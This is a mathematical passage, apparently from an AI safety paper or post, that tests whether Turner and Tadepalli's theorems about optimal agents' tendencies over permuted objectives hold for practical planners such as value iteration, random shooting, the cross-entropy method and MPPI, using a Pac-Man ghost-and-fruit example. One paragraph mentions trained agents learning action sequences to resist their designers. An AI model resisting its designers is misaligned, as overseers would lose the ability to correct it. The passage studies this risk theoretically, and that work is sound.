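The condition that A and B contain every outcome matters because mistakes can otherwise decide the count. Suppose Pac-Man can also sit on a bench, an outcome in neither set. Four different utilities have 24 permutations, and the ideal chooser picks the ghost in 6, a fruit in 12 and the bench in 6. Another planner finds the best outcome 90 per cent of the time and runs into the ghost otherwise. When the bench is best, this planner gets the ghost 10 per cent of the time and never gets fruit, so these 6 permutations count for A and the count becomes 12 to 12.

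Ties cause a similar problem. If the utilities are 10, 10 and 0, the orbit has three members, and the ghost is among the best outcomes in two of them. A planner that always finds a best outcome but picks the ghost in a tie favours A in two of the three.

The criterion is sufficient but not necessary. For example, an agent that picks one of Pac-Man's three outcomes at random finds the best one only a third of the time but still favours fruit in every case.

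### When the search fails for some objectives

Suppose the planner meets the criterion for most permutations, but for a fraction $e$ of the orbit it doesn't favour the set that contains the best outcome. At worst, all of these failures are cases where the best outcome is in B and the planner favours A. An ideal chooser favours B in at least $n/(n+1)$ of the orbit, so

$$\frac{\text{parameters favouring B}}{\text{parameters favouring A}}\;\ge\;\frac{\frac{n}{n+1}-e}{\frac{1}{n+1}+e}$$

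The table shows how quickly this guarantee weakens:

| Ideal chooser's $n$ | Ratio if $e$ = 1% | Ratio if $e$ = 10% | Guaranteed majority ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.91 | 1.31 | $e$ = 16.7% |
| 10 | 8.91 | 4.24 | $e$ = 40.9% |
| 1,000 | 89.9 | 8.90 | $e$ = 49.9% |

With a larger $n$, the majority holds at a higher failure rate $e$, but $e$ still limits the size of the majority. However many outcomes B contains, the guaranteed ratio stays below $(1-e)/e$, which is 9 if $e$ is 10 per cent. For the bound to guarantee odds of a thousand to one, the planner would have to fail on fewer than one objective in a thousand.

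The fraction $e$ counts objectives, not runs, and an objective can count towards it only if at least half of its runs fail. A planner that fails in 40 per cent of its runs under every objective therefore has an $e$ of zero. A planner that succeeds in 80 per cent of its runs overall, but always for most objectives and never for the rest, could have an $e$ as high as 20 per cent. In general, $e$ is at most twice the overall failure rate. For $n=2$, an average success rate above about 92 per cent is thus enough to guarantee a majority, provided that the average gives every objective in the orbit equal weight.

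Failures would matter much less if they were spread randomly across permutations. Some would turn a win for B into a win for A, but others would do the opposite, so B would keep its majority until the planner failed on half the orbit. In practice, a search is more likely to fail when the best outcome is hard to reach, and the hard-to-reach outcomes may all be in the same set.

Suppose a planner in the three-region example never finds the cherry but always takes the better of the ghost and the apple. It wrongly ends up outside B in only one of the six cases, when the cherry is worth 10, the ghost 5 and the apple 0. (When the cherry is worth 10 and the apple 5, it takes the apple, which is also in B.) That one failure reduces the score to 3–3, because the planner is effectively choosing between one ghost and one fruit. Similarly, if B has a thousand fruits and the planner can find only ten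 of them, the ratio is ten to one.

In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli gave an example in which the failures would all be on the side of B. Suppose an agent for Montezuma's Revenge gets a reward of 1 for being in the initial state and 0 for everything else. Any reasonable learning algorithm learns to stay put. Swapping the rewards of the initial and final states should make the agent complete the game, but most algorithms of the time couldn't learn to reach the final state. Turner and Tadepalli said that trained agents were not yet dangerous for the same reason, because they couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist their designers.

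Hard-to-reach outcomes can also be in A, in which case the planner's failures increase B's majority. Predicting the direction of the error therefore requires knowing which outcomes the planner misses, not just its overall failure rate.

### Nearly the best score

A planner can fall only slightly short of the best possible score, a common measure of planner quality among researchers, and still have the opposite tendency to the one the theorem predicts. For example, there are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 9.98 and 0 to three outcomes, one of which is the ghost. Suppose the planner always gets within 0.05 of the best score, but takes the ghost whenever the ghost is that close. It then takes the ghost in the four cases where the ghost's utility is 10 or 9.98.

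An appendix to Turner's doctoral thesis extends some of the earlier results on optimal agents to slightly suboptimal ones. He warns that the permitted shortfall may be so small that the results "do not seem very practically interesting". In the three-outcome example, the shortfall must be smaller than the gap between the best outcome and the best one in the other set, and that gap can be arbitrarily small.

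### Running the search for longer

A poor planner might acquire the tendency if it runs for long enough, and Turner and Tadepalli conjecture something like this. Let $p_t$ be the choice probabilities of a procedure that has run for $t$ steps, and suppose they converge to the probabilities $p$ of a procedure that favours B under most permutations. They expect that, "under rather mild conditions", $p_t$ also favours B under most permutations after some finite time.

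This is true for a single orbit without ties. Under each permutation, $p$ favours either A or B by some margin, so $p_t$ favours the same set once it is close enough to $p$. An orbit of $d$ outcomes has at most $d!$ members, so for all large enough $t$, $p_t$ and $p$ favour the same set under every permutation.

The conjecture can fail when there are ties. The simplest case is a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, so permuting it changes nothing. Suppose that at time $t$ the procedure picks the ghost, which is in A, with probability $\frac12+\frac{1}{2t}$. A and B tie in the limit, which satisfies the definition, but the procedure favours A at every finite time.

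This also happens with utilities that aren't constant. The satisficer with a threshold of 3 ties in four of Pac-Man's six cases and favours fruit in the other two. A procedure that converges to it, but breaks those ties slightly in favour of the ghost, favours the ghost four to two at every finite time.

Even without ties, different orbits can need different amounts of time, with no upper limit, but the definition requires a single finite time that works for every orbit. Turner and Tadepalli's example is value iteration, a standard algorithm that finds an optimal policy by repeatedly updating its estimate of how much reward each state leads to. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Huang, 2013) describes a three-state problem with a choice between an immediate reward and a stream of later rewards that is worth slightly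 more. The closer the two are in value, the more rounds value iteration needs to choose correctly.

Their problem can be adapted to Pac-Man. The ghost gives its whole value at once, while each fruit gives its value in equal rewards forever, starting one step later. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. After $j$ rounds, value iteration includes only the first $j$ of the fruit's rewards, which make up a fraction $1-0.9^j$ of its value. After 50 rounds, a fruit worth 10 appears to be worth about 9.95. If the utilities are 10, 9.98 and 0, value iteration then favours the ghost in four of the six ways to assign them. From round 59 onwards, it favours fruit in four. If the middle utility is 9.9998, this change takes 103 rounds, and bringing the top two values closer together can raise the number without limit, so no fixed number of rounds is enough for every orbit.

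Limited numerical precision removes this obstacle. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* explains that if a fixed number of bits is enough to write down the problem, two policies can't differ in value by an arbitrarily small amount.

From this, the paper (2013) derives a number of rounds that guarantees an optimal policy and grows only polynomially with the number of bits. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) shows that the number of operations needed to compute a nearly optimal policy doesn't depend on the number of bits, but such a policy can still favour the wrong set.

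The conjecture also assumes that the procedure converges to a procedure that has the tendency. If it converges to something else, more computing time won't fix the problem. Gradient descent, for example, may converge to a local minimum of the cost that isn't the global minimum.

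## Do random shooting and the cross-entropy method qualify?

Both planners can qualify if they draw enough plans, although neither satisfies the symmetry condition. In the three-region example, random shooting with at least 31 plans favours the larger set in four of the six cases, the same as an ideal chooser. The cross-entropy method (CEM) matches this after refitting its distribution twice, but it can lose an outcome that random shooting would have found with the same number of simulations.

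Random shooting and the cross-entropy method both draw plans from a proposal distribution. The main obstacle for both is an outcome's proposal mass, which is what we call the probability that a single draw leads to that outcome.

### Drawing plans instead of outcomes

Random shooting resembles the best-of-$k$ chooser in Turner and Tadepalli's proofs, but it draws $k$ plans rather than $k$ outcomes, so outcomes that many plans lead to come up more often. We can work out how much this matters by averaging over an orbit.

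Suppose that no two outcomes have the same utility. Let $D$ be the set of different outcomes that the $k$ plans lead to. The planner takes the best outcome in $D$. It draws its plans without using the utilities, so permuting them doesn't change $D$, and over the whole orbit each member of $D$ is the best one equally often. For a given set of draws, the planner therefore ends up in B under a fraction $|D\cap B|/|D|$ of the permutations. Averaging over the draws as well gives

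$$\text{average of } f(B\mid\theta')\text{ over the orbit}\;=\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|D\cap B|}{|D|}\right]$$

With one draw, $D$ has one member and the right-hand side is B's proposal mass. As $k$ grows, $D$ comes to include every outcome that the planner can draw at all, and the right-hand side approaches B's share of the outcomes. (For a chooser that draws outcomes uniformly, it equals B's share whatever $k$ is, because every outcome is equally likely to be in $D$.)

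In the three-region example, the average starts at 4.55 per cent and approaches two-thirds. The table gives the chance that random shooting ends up with a fruit:

| Plans drawn | Ghost best | Ghost second | Ghost worst | Average | Cases favouring fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.55% | 4.55% | 4.55% | 4.55% | 0 of 6 |
| 15 | 0% | 29.2% | 50.3% | 26.5% | 2 of 6 |
| 31 | 0% | 51.0% | 76.4% | 42.5% | 4 of 6 |
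| 44 | 0% | 63.7% | 87.1% | 50.3% | 4 of 6 |
| 300 | 0% | 99.9% | 100% | 66.6% | 4 of 6 |

If the ghost is the worst outcome, the planner gets it only when all $k$ draws lead there, which has probability $0.9545^k$. This falls below one half at 15 draws. If the ghost is second-best, the planner gets it unless at least one draw leads to the best fruit. The probability is then about $0.97725^k$, which falls below one half at 31 draws. With fewer than 15 draws, the planner favours the ghost in all six cases.

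With 31 or more draws, random shooting satisfies definition 3.5 with $n=2$. It favours the ghost only when the ghost is best. Swapping the ghost's value with either fruit's then makes that fruit best, and the planner finds it more than half the time. So random shooting has the tendency the theorem describes, even though it violates the symmetry condition.

With 31 draws, the planner favours fruit in four of six cases, but averaged over all six, it reaches the ghost more than half the time. Its average probability of reaching fruit passes one half only at 44 draws. The theorems concern the number of cases in which a planner favours B, so they don't guarantee that it usually ends up in B.

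Random shooting uses only the order of the scores, so utilities of 1,000, 1 and 0 lead to the same choices as 10, 5 and 0. The six cases in the table therefore cover every list of three different utilities.

With utilities of 10, 10 and 0, a planner that keeps the first of the best plans it draws gets the ghost about 98 per cent of the time whenever the ghost ties for best, even if it draws many plans. This happens for two of the three members of the orbit, so random shooting qualifies only if the set of admissible utility functions excludes those with ties. Definition 3.5 allows this, since reordering a list without ties never creates a tie.

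### How many draws a long plan needs

An outcome with proposal mass $m$ turns up at least once in $k$ draws with probability $1-(1-m)^k$. For this to exceed one half, the planner needs more than

$$k=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-m)}\approx\frac{0.69}{m}$$

draws. Long plans can make $m$ tiny. Suppose Pac-Man has to take the correct turn at each of ten junctions, with two ways to go at each. A random plan gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024, so the planner needs 710 draws for an even chance of finding the correct sequence. Each further junction doubles the number, and for twenty junctions it is about 727,000. The 9,000 simulations that some standard planners use for each decision are enough for thirteen junctions but not for fourteen.

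A larger set B doesn't solve this problem if all of it lies at the end of the same difficult route. Suppose a wrong turn at any of the ten junctions leads to the ghost, and the correct sequence leads to a room with a thousand fruits, one of which the plan then picks at random. An ideal chooser favours fruit under a thousand times as many permutations as the ghost. Random shooting favours fruit only if, more than half the time, it draws at least one fruit that is worth more than the ghost. If $j$ fruits are worth more than the ghost, each draw finds one of them with probability $j/1{,}024{,}000$. With 9,000 draws, $j$ must be at least 79, so the planner favours the ghost whenever fewer than 79 fruits beat it. The ratio depends heavily on the number of draws:

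| Plans drawn | Permutations favouring fruit, for each one favouring the ghost |
|---|---|
| 710 | 0.001 |
| 7,100 | 9 |
| 9,000 | 12 |
| 71,000 | 99 |
| 710,000 | 1,000 |

A planner with 710 draws has a thousand-to-one tendency in the wrong direction, and it needs a thousand times as many draws to match the ideal chooser.

The junctions are a harsh example because a single mistake is fatal. On a real robot, many different action sequences lead to the same result, and the proposal mass of a useful outcome is hard to know in advance. A test in *IMWM* (2026) gives some idea of how rare good plans can be. In 95 of 100 situations from a cube task, a demonstrated action sequence had a lower cost than all 256 randomly drawn noisy sequences. Some of the noisy sequences might still have succeeded at the task, and the noise was not quite the same as the planner's.

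### The cross-entropy method

CEM tries to get around small proposal mass by moving its proposal distribution towards good plans. Dambreville (2018), in *Cross-Entropy method*, explains that it began as a way to simulate rare events and became an optimizer when researchers treated finding a near-best solution as the rare event. In each round, the usual version draws plans from a normal distribution and refits that distribution to the elites, and after the last round it returns the mean as its plan. For elites $a_1,\dots,a_K$, the new mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are given by

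$$\mu=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K a_i,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K(a_i-\mu)^2$$

If a plan has many actions, the distribution has a mean and a standard deviation for each one. The method is named after the way it chooses the new distribution. It picks the normal distribution with the smallest cross-entropy relative to the elites, which is the one that makes the elites most probable.

*LeWorldModel* (2026) starts from mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as the three-region example does, and keeps the 30 best plans in each round. *GEMS* (Zhao, Payani and Ding, 2026) draws 300 plans and keeps 30 in each of 30 rounds, for a total of 9,000 simulations.

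If a planner selected the top 10 per cent of its samples as elites, then stopped and carried out one elite at random, it would be the quantilizer described earlier, which favours the ghost in all six cases. CEM instead averages the elites and samples again.

Suppose the planner draws so many plans that we can ignore chance variation, keeps the top 10 per cent, and breaks ties at random. The table shows three cases. When the apple is best, the results mirror the rows for the cherry.

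| Ranking | First elites | Mean and standard deviation after one refit | Mean after two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost best | All ghost | 0 and 0.88 | 0 (ghost) |
| Cherry, ghost, apple | 23% cherry, 77% ghost | 0.54 and 1.27 | 2.63 (cherry) |
| Cherry, apple, ghost | 23% cherry, 23% apple, 54% ghost | 0 and 1.74 | 2.87 (cherry) |

After one refit the mean lies between −2 and 2 in every row, so a planner that stops there gets the ghost in all six cases. This happens even in the last row, where the ghost is the worst outcome and nearly half of the elites lead to fruit, because the cherry plans and the apple plans average out to a plan that leads to the ghost.

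In the second round, about 12.5 per cent of draws lead to the cherry because the refitted distributions in those two rows are wider than the original one. That is enough to fill the top 10 per cent, so every elite is above 2, and so is their mean. From the second refit onwards, CEM favours fruit in four of the six cases and meets definition 3.5 with $n=2$.

The number of refits needed depends on the elite fraction. If the planner kept only the top 2 per cent, the cherry plans would make up all the elites in the first round, and one refit would be enough. The number of rounds can also vary from one decision to the next. *When to Refine* (2026) proposes a planner that uses the state of the search after five rounds to determine whether to continue.

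Like random shooting, this version of CEM uses only the order of the scores, so any transformation of the utilities that preserves their order leaves the elites and the refit unchanged. The table therefore again covers every list of three different utilities. But CEM also depends on the positions of the elites, which are separate from their utilities. If the cherry region began at 4 instead of 2, with the ghost filling the gap, the cherry would keep its utility but would be much harder for CEM to reach. A rule that depends only on expected utilities and the number of options could not produce this difference.

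### What refitting adds

In the ten-junction problem, refitting makes a large difference if the score gives partial credit. Suppose a plan scores one point for each correct turn, and the planner starts with an even chance of turning either way at every junction. The top 10 per cent of plans in the first round average 7.7 correct turns. After the refit, each turn is correct with probability 0.77, so a new plan has a 7 per cent chance of getting all ten right, up from 0.1 per cent. After a second refit, that chance rises to 74 per cent.

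Without partial credit, the elites carry almost no information. If the planner draws 300 plans and one is the correct sequence, the other 29 of the 30 elites are random plans that tie at zero. Refitting to all 30 raises the chance of drawing the correct sequence from 1 in 1,024 to only about 1 in 740.

The theorems count permutations of the objective, so they require CEM to work on most of the objective's orbit. With one point for each correct turn, plans that differ in a single turn get similar scores. Shuffling those scores among the 1,024 possible end points almost always destroys this pattern, and refitting then gives the planner little help. CEM may therefore work very well on the objective that the engineer wrote and much less well on most of its orbit.

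### Narrowing too early

Refitting can also do harm when the cherry is harder to hit. In a modified example, only plans between 2.9 and 3.1 reach the cherry, and the rest of its old region goes to the ghost. This reduces the cherry's proposal mass from 2.275 per cent to 0.09 per cent. Every plan also receives a small effort penalty, $0.01a^2$, so the best plan that reaches the ghost is $a=0$.

Let the cherry be worth 10, the ghost 5 and the apple 0. All the cherry plans from the first round are among the elites, but they make up only 0.9 per cent of them. The other elites are ghost plans within about 0.12 of zero. The refitted distribution has mean 0.03 and standard deviation 0.29, so the cherry is now about ten standard deviations away, and the chance that a new draw reaches it is less than 1 in $10^{22}$. The planner settles on the ghost, and would do so even if the cherry were worth ten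 million, because the cherry plans were already at the top of the ranking.

With a realistic number of draws, the result is much the same. A first round of 300 plans contains a cherry plan 24 per cent of the time. If it contains exactly one, that plan widens the refitted distribution to a standard deviation of about 0.54, but the second round still has only about a 1 in 30,000 chance of containing another. Random shooting with the same total of 9,000 draws would find a cherry plan 99.97 per cent of the time.

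CEM now ends up with the ghost in three of the six permutations and the apple in the other three. It takes the ghost whenever the ghost ranks above the apple, wherever the cherry ranks. If the apple's region shrinks in the same way, to plans between −3.1 and −2.9, CEM ends up with the ghost in all six.

*LeWorldModel* notes that when an objective has several peaks, CEM is not guaranteed to converge to the highest one, and that it becomes harder to apply as the number of actions grows. Joseph and Bhatnagar (2018), in *A Cross Entropy based Optimization Algorithm with Global Convergence Guarantees*, report that earlier work found CEM to be only a local optimizer and gave counterexamples, although it often produces very good solutions in practice. In their test on a function of 80 variables with many local peaks, CEM did better when it started with larger samples.

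### Returning the best plan

Whether CEM qualifies also depends on which plan it returns. Zhao and colleagues, *LeWorldModel* and *Sample-efficient Real-time Planning with Curiosity Cross-Entropy Method and Contrastive Learning* (2023) all use the mean of the last distribution. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) use CEM to correct a robot's behaviour when it stops making progress, and their planner instead carries out the first few actions of the best sequence.

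In the original three-region example, a planner that returns the best plan doesn't need to refit. After one round of 300 draws, it has done exactly what random shooting does, and it favours fruit in four of the six cases. A planner that returns the mean after the same round and one refit favours the ghost in all six.

When the cherry region is narrow, the outcome depends on whether the planner returns the best plan of the last round or of the whole search. By the last round, the distribution has narrowed around zero, so the best plan in that round leads to the ghost. A planner that returns the best plan of the whole search gets the cherry if any round included a plan that reaches it. In practice, only the first round can include one, and it needs at least 772 plans for the chance to exceed one half.

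Some versions of CEM also carry good plans over from one round to the next. *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020) notes that the standard method discards all its samples, about 55,000 actions at each step under one common set of parameters. Its improved method, iCEM, adds 30 per cent of the elites to the next round's candidates. It doesn't carry over all the elites from one step to the next, because they lie close together and would probably outrank most of the new samples, so the distribution would narrow too quickly. The implementation in *Bilinear World Models* (2026) carries over the best five sequences and adds the current mean as a candidate.

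Once such a planner has drawn a cherry plan, it never loses that plan, because the plan ranks first in every later round. But the planner may not return it. The iCEM algorithm in *Progress-JEPA* (2026) keeps elites between rounds but still returns the mean. Suppose a planner built this way keeps 30 elites, and one of them leads to the narrow cherry region while the other 29 lie near zero. The mean is then about 0.1, which leads to the ghost. The next round has the same cherry plan and another 29 elites near zero, so the mean stays where it is and the planner sends Pac-Man to the ghost. To get the cherry, a planner must both keep the cherry plan and return the best plan it has.

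Keeping elites doesn't help to find the cherry in the first place. To help with that, iCEM also makes the random variations in successive actions resemble each other. *Bilinear World Models* starts with independent noise and gives more weight to its slow components, which produces smoother action sequences. Crosby and colleagues explain that independent noise gives plans whose actions don't fit together over time, and they estimate from recorded data which actions tend to occur together.

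Smoother proposals change which outcomes are easy to reach, but they don't make all outcomes equally easy. Suppose one outcome requires ten steps to the right and another requires alternating steps to the right and left, starting with the right. With independent choices, each sequence has probability 1/1,024. If the choices are perfectly correlated, the first sequence has probability one half and the second can never occur. A designer who wants a robot to move sensibly will prefer the correlated noise, but the theorem doesn't depend on whether outcomes are sensible. If most of set B requires jerky movements, smoother noise makes the planner less likely to qualify.

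### What the convergence proofs assume

According to Dambreville, the proofs that CEM converges to the best solution assume that the objective is deterministic and that the proposal distribution can concentrate on that solution. They also require the right settings for the elite fraction, the amount of smoothing and the number of samples.

In the example with the narrow cherry region, the first two assumptions hold: the same plan always gets the same score, and a normal distribution can shrink around any plan. The failure comes from the settings. *Cross-Entropic Learning of a Machine for the Decision* mentions global convergence results by Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein that depend on refinements, particularly to the elite fraction. In the example, if the planner keeps only the top 0.05 per cent of plans, less than the 0.09 per cent that lead to the cherry, every elite in the first round leads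 to the cherry, and so does their mean. But to get ten elites, the planner must then draw 20,000 plans in that round, while random shooting needs only 772 for an even chance of finding the cherry.

With smoothing, the planner moves only part of the way to the new mean and standard deviation. If it goes halfway, the standard deviation after the first round is 0.65 instead of 0.29, and the cherry is about four and a half standard deviations away instead of ten. This slows the narrowing, but a new draw is still about 300 times less likely to reach the cherry than one from the original distribution.

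Joseph and Bhatnagar propose a more direct remedy, an algorithm that draws most plans from the current distribution and a fixed share from the initial one, so no region becomes unreachable. They prove that it converges to the global optimum for a particular class of objectives. It also gives better-scoring elites more weight in the refit, so unlike ordinary CEM, it can respond to how valuable the cherry is.

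Mixing in the initial distribution isn't enough by itself. An ordinary CEM planner, with equal weights and 10 per cent elites, that takes a tenth of its draws from the initial distribution still occasionally finds a cherry plan. But these plans make up less than 0.1 per cent of the elites, so the mean stays near zero. The planner would do better if it returned the best plan it had ever drawn. With 30 rounds of 300 plans, and the first round drawn entirely from the initial distribution, it would find the cherry about 65 per cent of the time, which is enough to favour fruit in this case. Random shooting would still find the cherry more reliably.

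The assumption that the objective is deterministic fails if the world model predicts random outcomes and the planner simulates each plan only once. Dambreville gives an example with a coin toss $x$ and a decision $d$ that may depend on it, each equal to 0 or 1. The reward is $2x+d$, so the best decision is always $d=1$, which gives an average reward of 2. CEM draws 100 samples and keeps the best ten as elites. Almost all of the elites have $x=1$, because every sample with $x=1$ beats every sample with $x=0$. The planner therefore learns to choose $d=1$ when $x=1$, but it gets almost no elites with $x=0$ and continues to choose at random in that case. Its average reward is 1.75.

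Selecting for luck in this way can also move CEM towards a worse option. Suppose half of the planner's draws lead to an apple worth 5 for certain. The other half lead to a gamble that gives a cherry worth 10 with probability 20 per cent, and otherwise a ghost worth 0. If the planner simulates each plan once, 10 per cent of all plans score 10, and all of these are gambles. They fill the elites, so the next distribution moves towards the gamble, although its expected utility is 2 and the apple's is 5. Turner and Tadepalli's results for lotteries cover rules that choose by expected utility, which this planner doesn't compute. It could estimate expected utility by simulating each plan many times and averaging the scores, but the same number of simulations would then cover far fewer plans.

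## Does MPPI inherit the result for Boltzmann-rational choosers?

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) doesn't automatically inherit the result. It weights plans with the same exponential formula that a Boltzmann-rational chooser applies to outcomes, so an outcome gets extra weight if many plans lead to it. It also executes an average of the plans. Because of these two differences, the proof for Boltzmann-rational choosers doesn't cover MPPI. In the three-region example with temperature 1, MPPI favours fruit in two of the six cases if it updates its plan once, and in four if it updates twice. If the utilities are a tenth as large, it favours the ghost in all six cases after one or two updates.

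### How MPPI weights plans

Fazlyab, Sharifi and Wang (2026), in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, derive the algorithm from a trade-off. The planner starts with a normal distribution $\pi$ centred on its current plan $\mu$. It then looks for a distribution $\rho$ that favours high-scoring plans without differing too much from $\pi$. If $u(a)$ is the utility of plan $a$ and $T$ is the temperature, the quantity to minimize is

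$$-\mathbb{E}_\rho[u(a)]+T\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$$

The KL divergence in the second term measures how much $\rho$ differs from $\pi$, and it is zero only if they are the same. The solution is called the Gibbs distribution:

$$\rho^*(a)=\frac{\pi(a)\,e^{u(a)/T}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The Gibbs distribution $\rho^*$ minimizes the quantity above because it equals $-T\ln Z+T\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\rho$, and the second is zero only when $\rho=\rho^*$.

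MPPI moves its current plan to the mean of the Gibbs distribution and leaves the spread of $\pi$ unchanged. The exact update is

$$\mu'=\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{u(a)/T}\,a\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{u(a)/T}\big]}$$

A real planner can't usually compute these averages, so it draws $N$ plans $a_1,\dots,a_N$ from $\pi$ and uses

$$\mu'\approx\frac{\sum_i e^{u(a_i)/T}\,a_i}{\sum_i e^{u(a_i)/T}}$$

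This estimate is noisy and, as Fazlyab and colleagues point out, generally biased as well. Both errors shrink as $N$ grows.

### Outcomes that many plans lead to

The Boltzmann rule in Turner and Tadepalli's proposition A.11 gives each option a weight of $e^{u/T}$ and counts each option once. In the Gibbs distribution, an outcome's weight is the total weight of all the plans that lead to it. If outcome $o$ has utility $u_o$ and proposal mass $m_o$, its probability is proportional to

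$$m_o\,e^{u_o/T}=e^{(u_o+T\ln m_o)/T}$$

A planner that drew one plan from the Gibbs distribution would therefore behave like a Boltzmann-rational chooser with $T\ln m_o$ added to each outcome's utility. This term penalizes outcomes that are hard to reach. In the three-region example, the penalty is $3.74\,T$ smaller for the ghost than for either fruit. The ghost keeps this advantage when the utilities are permuted, so the symmetry condition fails.

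If the cherry is worth 10, the ghost 5 and the apple 0, with $T=1$, the Boltzmann rule picks the cherry 99.3 per cent of the time. In the Gibbs distribution, the cherry's lead over the ghost shrinks from 5 to 1.26, and the cherry gets only 78 per cent of the weight.

That would still be enough to favour the cherry if the planner drew a plan from this distribution.

### Executing the average

But MPPI executes the mean. The plans that lead to the cherry average 2.37, and nearly all the other weight is on ghost plans, which average 0. The mean is therefore 78 per cent of 2.37, or 1.85. The cherry region begins at 2, so Pac-Man runs into the ghost even though most of the weight is on cherry plans. The mean would pass 2 only if cherry plans had more than 84 per cent of the weight.

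A second update moves the mean into the cherry region. The planner now draws plans around 1.85, 44 per cent of them lead to the cherry, and the new mean is 2.73. The table shows exact updates at temperature 1. When the apple is worth more than the cherry, the results are mirrored.

| Ranking | Boltzmann rule picks fruit | Gibbs weight on fruit | Mean after one update | Mean after two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
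| Ghost best | 0.7% | 0.02% | 0.00 (ghost) | 0.00 (ghost) |
| Cherry, ghost, apple | 99.3% | 78.0% | 1.85 (ghost) | 2.73 (cherry) |
| Cherry, apple, ghost | 99.995% | 99.8% | 2.34 (cherry) | 2.93 (cherry) |

With one update, MPPI favours the ghost in four of the six cases, the opposite of the tendency in the theorem. With two updates, it favours the ghost only when the ghost has the highest value. In those cases, swapping the ghost's value with either fruit's redirects MPPI away from the ghost, so for this orbit it satisfies definition 3.5 with $n=2$.

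The last row is better than the corresponding CEM result, a mean of 0 after one refit. In MPPI, a cherry plan worth 10 has 148 times the weight of an apple plan worth 5, so the two hardly cancel out.

But if the two fruits are worth the same, their effects on the mean cancel out. Suppose the cherry and the apple are both worth 10 and the ghost 0. The Gibbs distribution puts 99.9 per cent of its weight on fruit, split evenly between the two sides. The exact mean is 0, which leads to the ghost, the worst outcome. Further exact updates don't help, because everything remains symmetric around 0.

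A robot that can pass an obstacle on either side has the same problem, since averaging the two routes can give a plan that hits the obstacle. Fiedler and Borghi (2026), in *Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, call the problem well known and cite a recent MPPI variant that clusters plans to avoid it.

In practice, sampling noise breaks the tie. Fiedler and Borghi give a formula for how much the updated mean changes when the current mean changes slightly. With one action per plan, it is the variance of the Gibbs distribution divided by the variance of the sampling distribution. In the tied case, this ratio is about 5.7 at 0, so each update magnifies a small displacement almost sixfold. About 14 of 300 sampled plans lead to fruit, and chance differences between the two sides typically shift the mean by about 0.65 in the first update.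 An exact update from 0.65 gives 2.25, which leads to the cherry. The planner therefore almost always meets the ghost with one update but usually gets fruit with two.

MPPI does worse on the other two members of this orbit. If the ghost and the cherry are both worth 10 and the apple 0, the first update gives a mean of about 0.06, and the mean then moves so slowly that it would take roughly 2,000 exact updates to reach the cherry. MPPI therefore favours the ghost in two of the three members for any ordinary number of updates, whereas the Boltzmann rule favours fruit in all three. When the ghost ties for best, the Boltzmann rule picks it just under half the time, because the apple keeps a tiny share of the probability.

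### The size of the utilities

Unlike random shooting and CEM, which use only the ranking of the plans, MPPI and the Boltzmann rule depend on how large the differences in utility are relative to the temperature. The table shows how many of the six cases favour fruit at temperature 1 when the utilities change in proportion:

| Utilities | Boltzmann rule | One draw from the Gibbs distribution | MPPI, one update | MPPI, two updates |
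|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 50, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.05, 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the utilities shrink, the Boltzmann rule gets closer to choosing at random among the three outcomes, which gives fruit two-thirds of the time. The Gibbs distribution instead gets closer to the planner's original sampling distribution, which gives the ghost 95 per cent of the time. The two distributions approach each other when the utilities are large.

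More updates can compensate for small utilities. With utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, exact MPPI starts to favour fruit in two of the six cases at the eleventh update and in four after about eighteen. But the first update moves the mean by only about 0.055, and with 300 samples the random error is just as large. For any fixed temperature and number of updates, utilities can be small enough that the exact planner stays at the ghost in all six cases. So MPPI doesn't satisfy definition 3.2 if $\Theta$ contains every list of utilities, although the Boltzmann rule does.

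An engineer could make the overall scale of the utilities irrelevant by setting the temperature to a fixed fraction of their range. MPPI and the Boltzmann rule can still give different results if the top two utilities are close together. With utilities of 10, 9.98 and 0 at temperature 1, MPPI still favours the ghost in all six cases after two updates, whereas the Boltzmann rule favours fruit in four.

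At very low temperatures, almost all the weight goes to the best plans in the sample. In the three-region example with no ties, one MPPI update then gives the same outcome as random shooting with the same draws. The average of several cherry plans is still above 2, so averaging them doesn't change the outcome. With at least 31 samples, MPPI favours fruit in four of the six cases, and the result no longer depends on the Boltzmann formula.

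### A smoothed version of the score

Repeated updates matter so much in these examples because MPPI is a form of gradient descent. Fazlyab and colleagues show that each exact update is a step downhill on a smoothed cost, called the free energy:

$$F(\mu)=-T\ln \mathbb{E}_{a\sim N(\mu,\Sigma)}\big[e^{u(a)/T}\big],\qquad \mu'=\mu-\frac{1}{T}\Sigma\,\nabla F(\mu)$$

"Preconditioned" in the title of their paper means that the gradient is multiplied by $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the sampling distribution. The original score in the three-region example is flat around 0, so its gradient there gives no direction. The smoothed cost slopes towards the better fruit because the expectation includes plans on both sides of the ghost region.

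Their convergence theorem assumes exact expectations and a bounded set of allowed plans. If the set is less than about 3.5 standard deviations wide, the theorem guarantees that the standard update keeps lowering the smoothed cost and that the gradient approaches zero. The theorem doesn't cover the three-region example, because any set that includes both fruits is more than 4 standard deviations wide.

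The width condition seems unnecessary, though. By the formula in their paper, the curvature of the smoothed cost after preconditioning is 1 minus the variance ratio above (or the corresponding matrix for longer plans). The curvature is never more than 1, because a variance can't be negative. Descent requires only an upper limit on curvature, so the exact standard update never raises the smoothed cost, however wide the set is.

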